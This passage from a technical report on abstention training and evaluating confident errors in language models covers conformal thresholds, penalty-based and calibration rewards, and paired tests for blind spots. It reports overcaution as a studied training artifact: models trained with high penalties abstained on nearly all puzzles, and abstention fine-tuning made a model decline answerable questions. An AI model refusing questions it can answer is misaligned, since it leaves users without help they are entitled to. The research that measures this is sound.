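Suppose a developer labels 499 questions like those in the invented set and chooses a limit of 10%. The threshold that accepts 9–1 splits lets through about 65 wrong answers, so it fails, because (65 + 1)/(499 + 1) is 13.2%. Accepting only unanimous answers lets through about 45, which passes, because (45 + 1)/(499 + 1) is 9.2%. With a limit of 5%, no threshold on semantic entropy would pass, and the model would have to abstain on everything.

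The threshold that passed keeps the share of all questions answered wrongly below 10%, but the model answers about half of the questions and gets 18% of those wrong. A developer who cares about the error rate among answers can use a different version, which computes an upper confidence bound on that rate for each threshold and accepts a threshold only if the bound is below the limit. For example, if 24 of 300 accepted answers are wrong, the measured rate is 8% but the 95% upper bound is about 11%, so the threshold would fail a 10% limit.

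Either way, the guarantee holds on average, not for each question. An error rate of 10% over 1,000 answers could consist of 5% on 900 questions about common subjects and 55% on 100 about rare ones. The guarantee also depends on new questions resembling the labelled ones. It no longer applies if users start asking about another field, or if a legislature changes the law after the developer collects the labels.

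A conformal threshold therefore reveals how large the blind spot is but not which answers are in it.

### Rewards for being right

Labels can do more if they are used in the training itself. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) proposes Reinforced Hesitation, which uses the same reward as the experiment by Che and colleagues: 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% when λ is 1, 83% when λ is 5, and 91% when λ is 10.

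Telling a model about the penalty for wrong answers isn't enough to make it abstain when it should. When Mohamadi and colleagues described penalties of up to 100 points to 11 leading models of 2025, most abstained on less than 1% of questions, even though often more than 10% of their answers were wrong.

Training with the reward worked much better. On competition maths problems, Qwen3.5-4B had the following results.

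| Penalty λ during training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

With λ = 1, the model made nearly half as many errors and lost only one percentage point of right answers. With λ = 10, it gave up 29% of its right answers to avoid 76% of its wrong ones.

High penalties can make training unstable. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, a smaller model trained with λ = 10 abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles at around step 80, but on only 10% by step 300. With λ = 20, it eventually abstained on everything. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports similar sensitivity in a 2-billion-parameter model. With a penalty of 1 for errors, the model abstained on 7% of medical exam questions when abstaining lost 0.25 points,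 78% when it scored zero, and 100% when it gained 0.3.

Jha and colleagues also ran into the opposite problem on open-ended maths questions, where the same model almost never wrote "I don't know" before training. Reinforcement learning therefore had no abstentions to reward, and the model still never abstained afterwards. Fine-tuning it first on data where a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know" got it to start abstaining. Label-free abstention training could do the same, and would choose which questions to abstain on less arbitrarily. It would need a moderate share of abstentions, though, because a version that began with about 60% abstentions lost too many right answers.

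#### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q along with its answer. Their method, RLCR, uses the reward

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score, the squared gap between confidence and outcome. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0.95 gets −0.90, while one with 0.5 gets −0.25.

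The model maximizes its expected reward by giving its most probable answer and stating an honest confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence q to state is p, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model can't gain by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero, which has an expected reward of zero.

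When all samples gave the same wrong answer, the label-free confidence reward described earlier was highest for a stated confidence of 1. RLCR gives that response the lowest possible reward, −1, because it checks the answer against the label.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 labelled examples from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They compared the resulting model with the same model trained only to answer correctly.

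| Measure | Right answers rewarded | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC, HotpotQA | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Calibration error, six other datasets | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC, six other datasets | 0.50 | 0.68 |

Calibration improved much less on the other datasets. The gain in ranking on HotpotQA is also smaller than it looks in the table, since the token probabilities of the ordinary model's answers already had an AUROC of 0.72. On the other datasets their AUROC was 0.60, so RLCR's ranking carried over to new material better than theirs did.

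Mohamadi and colleagues found that Reinforced Hesitation scored higher than a confidence-based version whenever errors carried a penalty. But stated confidence is more flexible, because a developer can change the threshold after training, while Reinforced Hesitation needs a separate model for each penalty. The researchers also trained one model to adjust to a penalty given in the prompt, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separate models.

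Correctness rewards penalise confident errors directly, since a wrong answer loses points however often the model repeats it, but they do so only on questions with labels. On a new question, the model has to recognise the error using what it learned from the labelled ones. This is easier in mathematics, where problems share methods, than for isolated facts.

### Documents and programs

Retrieval, in which a system looks up documents before the model answers, is the only one of these sources that can stay current as facts change. If the time limit for accident claims changes, checking the current statute would reveal that the old answer is outdated, while a second model trained before the change would probably repeat it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* also recommends better models or grounding answers in sources over consensus among models.

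Retrieval can also supply the right answer where a model would otherwise have to abstain, which would matter most for rare subjects. Asaria and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's error rate was 89% for the least popular quarter of entities and 32% for the most popular quarter. But documents about obscure subjects are scarce, and a search for a common misconception may return pages that repeat it. The model also has to use the documents it finds, and *DeclineCraft* showed that fine-tuning for abstention can make it decline questions that those documents answer.

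Programs can check some answers almost perfectly. A calculator shows that 17 × 24 is 408, even if a model consistently answers 398. Tests can expose faulty code, and a proof checker can reject an invalid proof. Such checks also provide labels for correctness rewards with little effort, which is one reason so much research on those rewards uses mathematics and puzzles. But a program can check the year of an obscure event only against a reliable record.

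### What each source costs

| Source | Main cost | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model, no labels | One reading or answer per question | Errors that the second model doesn't repeat | Shared misconceptions |
| Cross-model probe | A reading per question, and labelled answers for training | Some self-consistent errors, with fewer right answers lost | Errors unlike the labelled ones |
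| Calibrated weaker model | Unlabelled questions, answered once by both models | Groups of answers with too much confidence | Which answers are wrong |
| Conformal threshold | A few hundred labels | The error rate at each threshold | Which accepted answers are wrong |
| Correctness rewards | Thousands of labels and a training run | Confident errors on labelled and similar questions | Isolated false facts without labels |
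| Retrieval | A search per question and an up-to-date collection | Outdated and false beliefs | Facts with no reliable document |
| Programs | A checker for each kind of task | Nearly all errors in checkable answers | Most factual errors |

A developer can also use a cheap source to decide where to use an expensive one. Suppose the developer can pay to label 221 of the 650 confident answers in the invented set. Labeling a random selection would find about 44 errors. If the second model shares 10% of the errors, labeling the 221 answers on which the two models disagree would find 117. The developer can then correct the training targets for those errors and keep the 104 right answers that would be lost by abstaining on every disagreement.

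With 60% overlap, the advantage is smaller. The models disagree on 156 answers, which include 52 errors, compared with 31 in a random selection of the same size. The other 78 errors are on questions where the models agree, so the developer would also need to label a random sample of the answers to those questions or check them against documents.

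## How can one tell whether the blind spots have grown?

After training a model to abstain, a developer will probably check it with one or two of the usual summary scores, but these can improve or stay the same even when the model gives confident wrong answers more often than before. To detect this, the developer has to follow individual questions through training and compare the model's answers with known correct ones. This requires labels only for testing, so the training itself can stay label-free.

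### Scores that can hide the harm

The error rate among answered questions falls whenever coverage falls, as long as the model abstains on errors more often than chance. In the invented set of 1,000 questions, the untrained model answered everything and got 380 wrong. Suppose that after training it answers 631 questions and gets 149 wrong, all of them confidently. The blind spot has grown from 130 questions to 149, even though the error rate among answered questions has fallen from 38% to 24%. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) calls the share of all questions answered wrongly "generalized risk". This measure doesn't reveal the growth either, since it falls from 38% to 15%.

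In real models, much of an apparent gain can come from answering less. In *DeclineCraft*, fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter model to abstain raised its rate of correct abstention from 36% to 89%, but the model then attempted only 44% of the questions it could have answered. A model trained by a different method abstained correctly 88% of the time while attempting 73% of answerable questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, without that training, matched the second model's abstention rate and attempted 79%.

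Calibration error has a different weakness. It can fall when a badly overconfident model becomes less confident, even if the model gets worse at ranking its answers. For example, a model might give ten answers, six right and four wrong. Before training, its confidence is 0.97 in each right answer and 0.95 in each wrong one. Its average confidence is 0.96 and its accuracy is 0.60, so with all ten answers in one bin the calibration error is 0.36. After training, its confidence is 0.72 in each right answer and 0.78 in each wrong one. The calibration error falls to 0.14, even though every wrong answer now ranks above every right one.

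The calibrated starting point that Sumit and colleagues used avoids this problem. In one run, they replaced half of the model's own answers with reference answers in each round. Raw calibration error fell by 0.072, which looks like an improvement, but relative to the calibrated start, the model had become underconfident by 19 percentage points.

AUROC measures ranking directly, but it gives every pair of answers equal weight, so better ranking among less confident answers can hide worse ranking among the most confident ones. The table ranks ten answers from most to least confident.

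| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| After | wrong | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong |

In both rows, a right answer outranks a wrong one in 16 of the 24 pairs, so AUROC is 0.67 each time. But if the model answers only its four most confident questions, its error rate is zero in the first row and 25% in the second. In the five-round experiment by Sumit and colleagues, AUROC also stayed steady while errors increased in the most confident fifth.

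The area under the risk–coverage curve, an existing score, detects this change. It averages the error rate over every possible cut-off, and in this example it rises from 0.23 to 0.39. A wrong answer at rank 1 counts at every cut-off and adds 0.29 to the average, while one at rank 10 adds only 0.01. This sensitivity to confident errors is useful for finding blind spots, though Traub and colleagues consider the weighting excessive and propose a score that depends only on accuracy and AUROC. Their score may be fairer for comparing methods, but it is identical for the two rows above.

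A developer should recheck the reference answer to every apparent confident error before counting it, because the input may be ambiguous or the reference answer wrong. On a set of small photographs, Traub and colleagues found that a few confident errors made an older evaluation score favour the worse of two methods. The images behind those errors were ambiguous or had wrong labels.

### Following each question through training

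Researchers already compare models question by question. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines a "negative flip" as a question that the old version of a model answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. In an example from *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026), an older Qwen model named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor named the howler monkey. *Alignment for Honesty* added abstention to this kind of comparison, with a table that sorts questions by whether the model was right, wrong or abstaining before and after training.

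Neither approach separates confident errors from uncertain ones. If a wrong answer appeared in six of ten samples before and all ten after, both approaches would count it as wrong both times. The following test adds the confidence signal.

1. Set aside labelled questions that play no part in training, and fix the signal and threshold.
2. Sample ten answers to each question from the untouched model. Sort the questions into confident errors, confident right answers and unsure ones.
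3. Train the model, then sample ten answers to the same questions in the same way.
4. Count how many confident errors stayed, how many the model now withholds, how many it corrected, and how many new ones appeared.

Here a confident error means that at least nine of the ten samples give the same wrong answer. An answer counts as withheld if the model says "I don't know" or if its samples disagree too much to pass the threshold.

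The results mean little without two comparison runs. The first samples the untouched model a second time and applies the same threshold at answer time. The second fine-tunes the model on the answers the recipe keeps, without "I don't know" targets, to isolate the effect of repeating its own answers. This run should train on each kept answer as many times as the abstention run does, because repetition alone can make a model more certain. Asaria and colleagues also used an own-answers control, but theirs included the doubtful answers.

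All the numbers in this table are invented.

| 1,000 held-out questions | Untouched model with threshold | Kept answers only | Abstention training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 confident errors: stayed | 110 | 121 | 106 |
| 130 confident errors: withheld | 20 | 8 | 22 |
| 130 confident errors: corrected | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| New confident errors from 350 unsure questions | 20 | 48 | 42 |
| New confident errors from 520 confident right answers | 0 | 1 | 1 |
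| **Confident errors afterwards** | **130** | **170** | **149** |
| Confident right answers afterwards | 517 | 538 | 482 |
| Error rate among confident answers | 20% | 24% | 24% |

In the last column, training removed 24 of the 130 confident errors, but the untouched model also lost 20 of them just from being sampled again. An answer that a model gives 80% of the time passes the nine-in-ten test on 38% of attempts. If it passes once, it will probably fail the next time, even though the model hasn't changed. Other answers just below the threshold pass by chance and replace it.

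Sampling noise would explain about 20 of the 42 new errors from the unsure group. Judging by the middle column, the rest seem to come from training on kept answers, and the "I don't know" targets seem to partly offset this effect. The trained model also has more errors and fewer right answers than the simple threshold at nearly the same coverage.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the same safeguard, comparing two samples from one model to measure how much they differ when the model hasn't changed. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, shows why one answer per question isn't enough. The study compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 on about 2,000 exam questions, with ten samples per question. A single run that always chose the most probable token flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of those changes were within sampling noise. It also missed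 179 of the 425 questions where the share of right answers had reliably changed.

#### Measuring how firmly an error has set

Ten samples can't distinguish a wrong answer with a probability of 0.97 from one at 0.999, since both will usually be unanimous. A finer measure comes from Sheng and Lu, who gave both versions of a model the old version's answer and compared how probable each found it:

drift = (mean log-probability under old model) − (mean log-probability under new model)

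If the average log-probability of a wrong answer's tokens rises from −0.105 to −0.020, roughly from 90% to 98% per token, the drift is −0.085. A negative drift on a wrong answer means that training has made the model more confident in it. To measure the drift, the developer only needs to score the original answer once with each model. Some of the rise may be specific to the answer's wording, so scoring a few versions of the same answer can help.

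Requiring a guess after each abstention also helps here. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) does this with a second prompt that tells the model always to answer. If the old wrong answer comes back in all ten samples, the model has learned to withhold the error without becoming less sure of it, and a different prompt might bring it out again.

### How many labels does it take?

A small audit can be enough to show that an error is rare. If a developer checks 300 answers and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below about 1%, because at a rate of 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time. Such an audit can test whether training has turned confident right answers into wrong ones, but it can't rule out a blind spot in a model that gets a fifth of its confident answers wrong.

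Comparing two rates takes more. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference d with 80% power, meaning that the test finds a real difference of that size four times in five:

N = 7.85 × V / d²

For two independent samples with rates p₁ and p₂, V is p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂). For rates of 10% and 13%, V is 0.203, so N, the number of questions needed in each sample to tell them apart, is about 1,770.

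A paired test, which asks the same questions before and after training, needs fewer questions because those whose results don't change no longer add noise. V is then the share of questions that become confident errors plus the share that stop being confident errors, minus d². If 6% become confident errors and 3% stop, the rate still rises by three percentage points, but V is only 0.089 and about 780 questions are enough. Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the paired test reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15.

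The change in the invented table is smaller, from 13.0% to 14.9%. With 43 new confident errors and 24 removed, a paired test would need about 1,450 questions to detect this reliably, and two independent samples would need about 5,200 each. With the table's 1,000 questions, the paired test would detect the change only about 64% of the time. Asaria and colleagues' comparison of labelled and label-free training had far fewer than 1,000 answered questions.

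Taking more samples per question helps detect smaller differences, but only up to a point. In a worked example, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) finds that going from one sample per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, treating samples from the same question as independent makes the results look more precise than they are.

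#### Labelling only what changed

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out that in a paired test, only the questions whose outcome differs between the two models carry information about which is better. Here, a question matters only if the model has become sure of an answer, stopped being sure of one, or switched from one confident answer to another. The developer can see many of these changes without labels, and so can avoid labeling most of the questions.

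In the last column of the invented table, the model becomes sure on 52 questions (42 wrong and 10 right), stops being sure on 71, and switches confident answers on 3. The developer needs to label only these 126 questions to calculate that confident errors rose by 19. At that rate, a test with 1,450 questions would need only about 180 labels. These labels measure the change in the blind spot but not its size. To estimate the size, the developer also has to label a random sample of confident answers. If the true error rate were 20%, a sample of 300 would give an estimate accurate to within about 4.5 percentage points.

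### When a model marks the answers

Developers often use a language model as the judge of whether an answer is right. If the judge catches a share s of wrong answers and mistakenly rejects a share f of right ones, the error rate it reports is

reported rate = s × (true rate) + f × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the true error rate among confident answers rises from 20% to 24% after training. The judge mistakenly rejects 5% of right answers both before and after. It catches 90% of the original model's errors but only 70% of the trained model's, perhaps because the trained model words them more assuredly. The measured error rate then falls from 22% to 20.6%, even though the true rate has risen.

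*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating s and f on answers that people have also marked, then correcting the reported rate. Solving the formula gives

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

This correction recovers the true rates, 20% and 24%, when it uses each model's own values of s and f. But if the developer estimates s and f on the original model and reuses them, the corrected rates are 20% and 18%. The correction then makes the result look more trustworthy, even though it still shows a fall when the true rate rose.

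*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found such a reversal in real data. It measured judge quality by s − f, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.09 when judging answers by Gemma 3 and 0.38 when judging answers by Qwen 2.5. Using shared values for both produced a confident estimate with the wrong sign. On mathematics, a judge from the Gemma 4 family scored 0.64 and 0.67, so sharing was much safer there.

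Two versions of one model should differ less than Gemma and Qwen do, but the developer should still check the judge separately on answers from before and after training. The developer should also give the judge the reference answer. Without it, the judge may share a misconception with the model and mark as correct the errors that the test is meant to count.

### Thresholds, wording, topics and rounds

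The developer should choose the threshold before seeing the results, then also report results at a stricter and a more lenient one. A fixed threshold shows how many errors reach users at that setting, but training can push more answers past it, both correct and incorrect. In the invented table, the model trained only on kept answers gives 708 confident answers, compared with 647 for the untouched model, and some of its extra errors come from giving more confident answers overall.

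To check whether the ranking has also got worse, the developer can compare the 647 most confident answers from each model. This requires a confidence signal with few ties. In Sumit and colleagues' experiment, the original model gave 283 of 600 answers a probability of at least 0.999999. Rounding the probabilities would have created many ties among these answers, and any method that lowered confidence would then have seemed to improve the ranking. The researchers kept exact log-probabilities instead.

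The signal must also come from the trained model. If the developer reuses scores computed before training, a wrong answer the model was unsure of then will stay on the unsure list even if the model now gives it confidently. The developer also can't rely on a threshold from another model. When Althoubi applied a confidence score fitted on Gemma 3 to Olmo 3, calibration error was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for a score fitted on Olmo 3.

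Asking each question in several wordings shows whether an error has really gone. A model might learn to abstain on one wording and still give the old wrong answer to four others. An error that appeared under two wordings might also spread to all five. But paraphrases don't replace new questions. If answers to five wordings of a question have a correlation of 0.8, then 5,000 answers to 1,000 questions carry about as much information as 1,190 independent ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* accounts for this by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, when it estimates uncertainty.

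Some of the test questions should come from topics absent from training, because that is where abstention has transferred worst. Results by topic can also differ from the average. Cacioli found that Llama 3.1 improved on Llama 3 overall but got worse at physics, while Qwen 3 improved on Qwen 2.5 overall but got worse at law. Splitting 1,000 questions among ten topics would leave only about 13 confident errors in each, too few to detect anything but a large change. It would be better to divide the questions into two or three groups chosen in advance. Famous and obscure subjects are an obvious choice, since models seem to learn abstention much more easily on the obscure ones.

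If training runs for several rounds, the developer should compare each new model with the original on the same labelled questions. Suppose every round adds seven confident errors per 1,000 questions. A comparison between neighbouring rounds is unlikely to detect that, but after five rounds the increase is 35 per 1,000. Testing after each of the five rounds also raises the chance of at least one false alarm from 5% to as much as 23%. A stricter significance level of 1% per test brings that chance back to about 5%, but requires roughly 50% more questions. If the developer uses the results to decide which version to keep, the final version needs a fresh set of labelled questions, because results on the old set will be biased towards whichever version happened to do well on it.
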